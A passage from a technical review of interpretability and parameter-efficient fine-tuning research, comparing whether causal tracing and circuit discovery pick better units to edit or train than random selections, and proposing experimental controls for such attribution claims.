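Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing shows where to edit individual facts. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and used ROME to replace each with a false answer at several layers. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, whereas it should be positive if tracing shows where to edit. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

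These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The researchers' other experiments are more informative because they used four editing methods and varied the goal, for example erasing or strengthening a fact instead of replacing it. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

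Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. Hase and colleagues do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing measures where the model carries a fact, while editing measures where changing the weights can alter the answer, so a successful edit does not confirm the localization that suggested it.

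### Training randomly chosen weights

If many sets of weights can carry the same change, randomly chosen ones should often be good enough. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, tested this on Meta's OPT models. They froze everything except a random selection of weights in the query and value matrices, which they drew once before training. The table shows average scores on 11 language tasks, with 1,000 training examples for each:

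| Method | Share of parameters trained (1.3B / 13B) | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 70.2 | 75.8 |
| LoRA | 0.12% / 0.05% | 70.8 | 75.9 |
| Random weights | 0.1% | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| Random weights | 0.01% | 70.3 | 76.1 |
| Random weights | 0.001% | 66.7 | 75.2 |

In the larger model, about 130,000 random weights did almost as well as all 13 billion.

Earlier researchers had treated random masks as a weak baseline. Xu and Zhang got good results by using much larger learning rates. To see why these are necessary, suppose a model's output is the sum of 100 weights and has to rise by 1. If all 100 are trainable, each needs to move by only 0.01, and a learning rate of 0.01 achieves this in one step. If only one weight is trainable, it has to move by 1, and the same step takes it 1 per cent of the way. A learning rate of 1 would work in one step, but with all 100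 weights trainable it would move the output 100 times too far. On a sentiment task with Llama-2-7B, the best learning rate was 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.05 for the sparsest random mask, which is 50,000 times as large. An experiment that uses one learning rate throughout can therefore make a random set of weights seem unable to fit the task when it is only training slowly.

The experiment shows that the trained weights are highly interchangeable, but not that any random set of neurons or heads would work. With about 27,000 training examples on a reading task, OPT-1.3B scored 81.2 per cent with full fine-tuning, 80.1 with 0.1 per cent of the weights trained, and 72.2 with 0.001 per cent. Masks made of whole columns scored lower than masks of scattered weights, and their scores fell faster as the number of trained weights shrank.

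### Circuits found before training

In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with larger units. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on five target tasks, including arithmetic, Boolean logic and sentiment, while also training it to preserve its answers to OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Before training, they searched for the circuit that performs the target task, counting each MLP matrix and each head's query, key, value and output matrices as separate components. They then compared training all parameters, only the 800 components in the circuit (about a fifth of the total), and 800 random components.

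The random set had the same ratio of attention to MLP components as the circuit. Without this matching, a random set of 800 components could contain far more or far fewer weights than the circuit, because one MLP matrix in Mistral-7B has 112 times as many weights as one head's query matrix.

Both restricted conditions gave higher accuracy than training everything, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random components. When the researchers varied the number of components from 500 to 4,000 on arithmetic, accuracy stayed between 71 and 76 per cent for circuits and 72 and 75 per cent for random sets.

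Two problems weaken the evidence. In these arithmetic runs, accuracy on OpenBookQA was between 24 and 27 per cent, and guessing among its four options would give 25, so the test can't show whether either selection protected existing abilities. The paper is also inconsistent about how much the model learned. In one place it reports that arithmetic accuracy never exceeds its starting value, and in another that unrestricted training raises it by 33 points from below 40 per cent. If the first report is right, the runs provide little evidence about how the choice of selection affects learning.

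### How circuits move during training

The researchers explain the near equality by arguing that a circuit found before training goes out of date. To measure this, they patched each connection between components before and during unrestricted training, and added up the absolute changes in its effect on the output. Connections in attention blocks generally changed more than those in MLP blocks. On a task of completing a repeated name, the changes came to 1.65 × 10⁻⁵ for attention and 0.84 × 10⁻⁵ for MLPs. On one test of factual knowledge, they came to 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.46 × 10⁻⁵.

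Circuits also changed when the model had little to learn. When the researchers trained only on sentiment examples that the model already answered correctly, the attention figure was 1.05, compared with 1.12 for ordinary sentiment examples. Much of the change may therefore have little to do with learning the task. Some of it may also be noise in the circuit search, since circuits found from two different samples of the same arithmetic data, in the same model, had a rank correlation of only 0.45 for attention connections. Repeating the search on an unchanged model would show how much apparent change to expect without training.

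If selection fails because it misses components that matter later, a larger circuit should do better. The best results came at 3,000 to 3,500 components, where the circuit beat random sets by 1 to 3 points. But a circuit of that size includes nearly 80 per cent of all components, and any two such sets must share at least 60 per cent of them, so the choice of components can make little difference.

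A better test is to select components from a circuit found after unrestricted fine-tuning, then return to the base model and train only those components. Chen and colleagues found that this clearly improved accuracy on arithmetic. If random sets did well only because almost any set works, knowing the later circuit should not have helped. But like NeFT, this approach requires the training run it is meant to replace.

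The paper also suggests that localization has looked useful in unlearning (training a model to lose knowledge or a skill) because factual knowledge depends more on MLP blocks, so its circuits should stay useful for longer. In the experiments, selecting by circuit beat random selection by 2.0 points when removing knowledge of hazardous biology, but only by 0.3 points when removing the skill of completing repeated names. The difference is in the predicted direction but too small to confirm the explanation.

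### Predicting the circuit before training

Three months later, three of the same researchers tried to predict the later circuit without a full training run. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, score each component by attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of patching effects like the one behind CircuitLoRA. They then fine-tune the model very slightly, for one pass through 1 per cent of the data at 1 per cent of the normal learning rate. The resulting change in the weights, Δθ, shows the direction in which training begins. If S is the gradient of a component's score with respect to the model's weights θ, the predicted score after full training is

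score(θ) + ½[S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

where K is the number of such small steps that full training is assumed to take. For example, suppose a component's score is 0.1 in the base model, and one step raises it by 0.02 at the start and by 0.04 at the far end. With K = 50, the predicted score is 0.1 + 50 × 0.03 = 1.6. The researchers average the predictions for ten random values of K.

This assumes that training continues in a straight line. If it does, a useful baseline would be to move the weights to θ + KΔθ and run attribution patching there, since the formula approximates that result. The researchers also picked the range of K by comparing predictions with fully fine-tuned models, which a real user would not have. Others could reuse the pattern they found, in which values between 10 and 80 suited tasks that the base model could hardly do, and values below 10 suited tasks that it could already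 partly do.

They applied the predictions in two ways. One trains only the 20 per cent of individual weights with the highest scores (the paper calls single weights "neurons"). The other adds LoRA to every component but gives higher ranks to those with higher scores, with an average rank of 8. The table shows accuracy in Mistral-7B:

| Basis for selection | Boolean, weights | Arithmetic, weights | Boolean, LoRA | Arithmetic, LoRA |
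|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 69.3% | 15.7% | 99.7% | 71.8% |
| Random | 88.3% | 43.8% | 99.6% | 76.4% |
| Base model ("static") | 87.5% | 55.8% | 99.8% | 83.5% |
| Model after slight training ("probing") | 92.8% | 87.2% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Predicted circuit | 98.5% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

On arithmetic, the choice of units made a large difference. Even units selected from the base model beat randomly selected ones, by 12 points for weights and 7 for LoRA, unlike in the earlier study. Most of the further gain came from the slight training run rather than the extrapolation formula. Running attribution patching on the slightly trained model closed 73 per cent of the gap between the base-model selection and the predicted circuit for weights, and 98 per cent for LoRA. The formula helped more on sums with more digits or steps. On language-understanding tasks, all the methods were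 within 3 points of each other. The paper's figures for these tasks are uncertain because the averages for its two methods differ by exactly ten points between two tables.

The learning rate may explain part of the arithmetic result. All runs used a rate of 0.00001 for three epochs. Full fine-tuning reached only 15.7 per cent on multiple-choice questions with seven options, where guessing would give 14.3, so it had barely begun to learn the task. Given Xu and Zhang's results, the random weights may also have needed a larger learning rate or more steps. The experiment shows that the predicted weights learn faster under these settings, but not that random weights would still do worse with settings that suit them.

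It is also unclear whether the method works because it predicts the later circuit. On four other tasks, Chen and colleagues compared the 50 units that each selection method scored highest with the top 50 in a fully fine-tuned model. The predicted units included 28 to 36 per cent of the later top 50, and units selected from the base model included 18 to 26 per cent. Both are far above chance, but the predictions still missed about two-thirds of the later units. Units selected after slight training included only 18 to 22 per cent, no better than the base model, although this way of selecting had been much more successful on arithmetic. The tasks differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the best units to train need not be the ones that matter most afterwards.

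The sizes of the two terms in the formula support the same conclusion. Even for the highest-ranked components, the score in the base model was at most a tenth of the extrapolated change. The ranking therefore depends mainly on how quickly a component's score changes with training, and hardly at all on what the component does beforehand.

### Removing facts so that they stay removed

The kind of localization can matter in unlearning. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds. One, which includes causal tracing, selects components by their effect on the model's output. The other looks for a particular mechanism, the MLP layers that retrieve facts about a subject and add them to the residual stream for later components to use.

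Training the lookup layers removed facts more robustly and with fewer side effects. The model was less likely to reveal the facts when a question came in a different format, and they were harder to restore by further training. A plausible reason is that editing the lookup layers keeps a fact out of the residual stream, while editing later components can block the answer to one kind of question but leave the fact in the stream, where other components can still read it.

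This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' results. Many layers may allow an edit that changes the answer to a given prompt, while far fewer allow one that holds up under other tests. Selections of layers that perform equally well on the training task should therefore also be tested with different question formats and attempts to undo the change. A more robust edit shows that those layers are a good place to intervene, but the model may also store the fact elsewhere.

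### Adapters in one band of layers

The choice of units also matters at a much coarser scale. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, trained rank-8 LoRA adapters in Llama-3.1-8B, either in all 32 layers or in a band of eight early, middle or late layers. They taught the model five kinds of things:

- new words, such as "daxel" for a bird
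- invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country
- rules of behaviour, such as asking for a recipient when a request for an email names none
- causal rules, such as that opening a certain valve lowers the temperature
- procedures, such as that a device is ready only after setup, activation and verification

Each kind had 25 items, with 8 or 10 training examples per item. The researchers chose these numbers so that an adapter in all layers could learn the material. They measured *acquisition* (correct answers to direct and reworded questions), *transfer* (correct answers in new contexts) and *boundedness* (not applying what was learned where it doesn't belong). For example, a model that has learned "daxel" should answer no when asked whether a daxel is a chair.

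The table shows one main contrast for each kind of learning, in percentage points. The second column of results comes from rank-32 adapters, and the third from another set of runs at the original rank. The last column shows how many of five models from different developers had a difference in the same direction.

| Learned material | Contrast | Main runs | Rank 32 | Repeat at rank 8 | Models that agree |
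|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Acquisition, early minus late | 20.9 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 4 of 5 |
| Facts | Transfer, late minus early | 42.7 | 43.5 | 48.7 | 5 of 5 |
| Behaviour | Boundedness, middle minus late | 21.6 | 23.8 | 24.9 | 5 of 5 |
| Causal rules | Transfer, middle minus early | 12.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4 of 5 |
| Procedures | Transfer, middle minus early | 28.7 | 16.5 | 22.2 | 5 of 5 |

The results for facts and behaviour are the most convincing. Late layers had a large advantage for facts in every set of runs, though it ranged from 8 to 63 points across the five models. The result for causal rules is weak. For words, Qwen2.5-14B was an exception, with late layers ahead by 48 points. Across all the measurements, the choice of model explained 34 per cent of the variation and the kind of learning 25 per cent, so a layer preference found in one model may not hold in another.

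At equal rank, an adapter in all 32 layers has four times as many parameters as one in a single band, so a difference between their results could come from capacity. To equalize the number of parameters, Ramnauth and Scassellati also raised the rank of the band adapters to 32 or lowered the rank of the full adapter to 2. For facts, an adapter in all layers transferred better than one in the late layers by 19 points in the main runs and by about 21 with either adjustment, so spreading an update over more layers helped even with the same number of parameters.

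For words, two results reversed when the rank of the full adapter was reduced. In the main runs, adapters in all layers scored 44 points higher on transfer than adapters in early layers, which scored 28 points higher on boundedness. With the reduced rank, adapters in early layers scored 11 points higher on transfer and 5 points lower on boundedness. The paper describes its main patterns as largely preserved, but that does not hold for these two results.

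Capacity is only part of the reason. The early-layer adapters apparently had the same settings in both sets of runs, yet their average transfer score was 40.6 per cent in one set and 64.2 in the other, and their average boundedness score was 68.0 in one and 46.4 in the other. For procedures, early-layer boundedness fell from 44.0 to 11.1 per cent. Each average covers only three random seeds.

Even the contrasts that hold up don't show that one band is responsible for a kind of learning. Late layers were the best band for new facts, but they reached only 52 per cent acquisition, compared with 90 per cent for all layers together. The bands also cover only three-quarters of the model. An adapter in eight layers spread evenly through the model would help show whether the late layers are special or facts require changes at several depths.

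### Controls for a convincing attribution

The most basic control is to train random sets that match the selected one in number of units, number of weights and kinds of matrices. This guards against crediting the selection with a result that almost any such set would give, or with the benefits of training fewer weights. If the selected units are mostly in the middle layers, the random ones should come from those layers too. Otherwise, a good choice of layer could be mistaken for a good choice of neuron. Several random sets are needed, because a selection with no merit will beat a single random set half the time, but will beat all of 19 random sets only one time in 20.

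Training everything except the selected units (the complement) tests whether the model needs those units to learn the behaviour. If training the complement works just as well, the selected units are not necessary, though they may still be sufficient. The complement is usually much larger, so its success does not make the selection a bad one. Its failure would be strong evidence that the model needs the selected units, because training many more weights would have failed to achieve what training the selected few can. For example, training adapters in every layer except the late ones would show whether Llama needs its late layers to learn new facts.

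Matching capacity and tuning learning rates separately keeps researchers from mistaking a difference in training set-up for a difference between components. For LoRA, matching capacity means matching the total number of trained parameters, not just the rank. The selected and random sets should each have their own learning-rate search, with equal effort spent on both, and should train until accuracy levels off. If the random sets catch up, the selection identified units that learn quickly, which is useful but supports a weaker claim.

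Researchers should repeat both the selection and the training with several random seeds, preferably on different samples of the data, to rule out luck. If accuracy stays the same while the selected units change from run to run, the units are probably interchangeable, and a claim about any particular unit is unreliable.

To find where ordinary fine-tuning makes its changes, which none of these controls shows, one has to train the model without restrictions and then apply the keep and omit tests described earlier to the selected set. Suppose the base model scores 40 on a task and the tuned model scores 70. If keeping only the changes to the selected units gives 65, and removing only those changes gives 45, the gain from unrestricted training depends heavily on these units. If the two scores are 42 and 69, the gain hardly depends on them, even if training them alone would also reach 70. Random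 sets are needed for comparison here too, because a large enough set will contain much of the update whichever units it includes.
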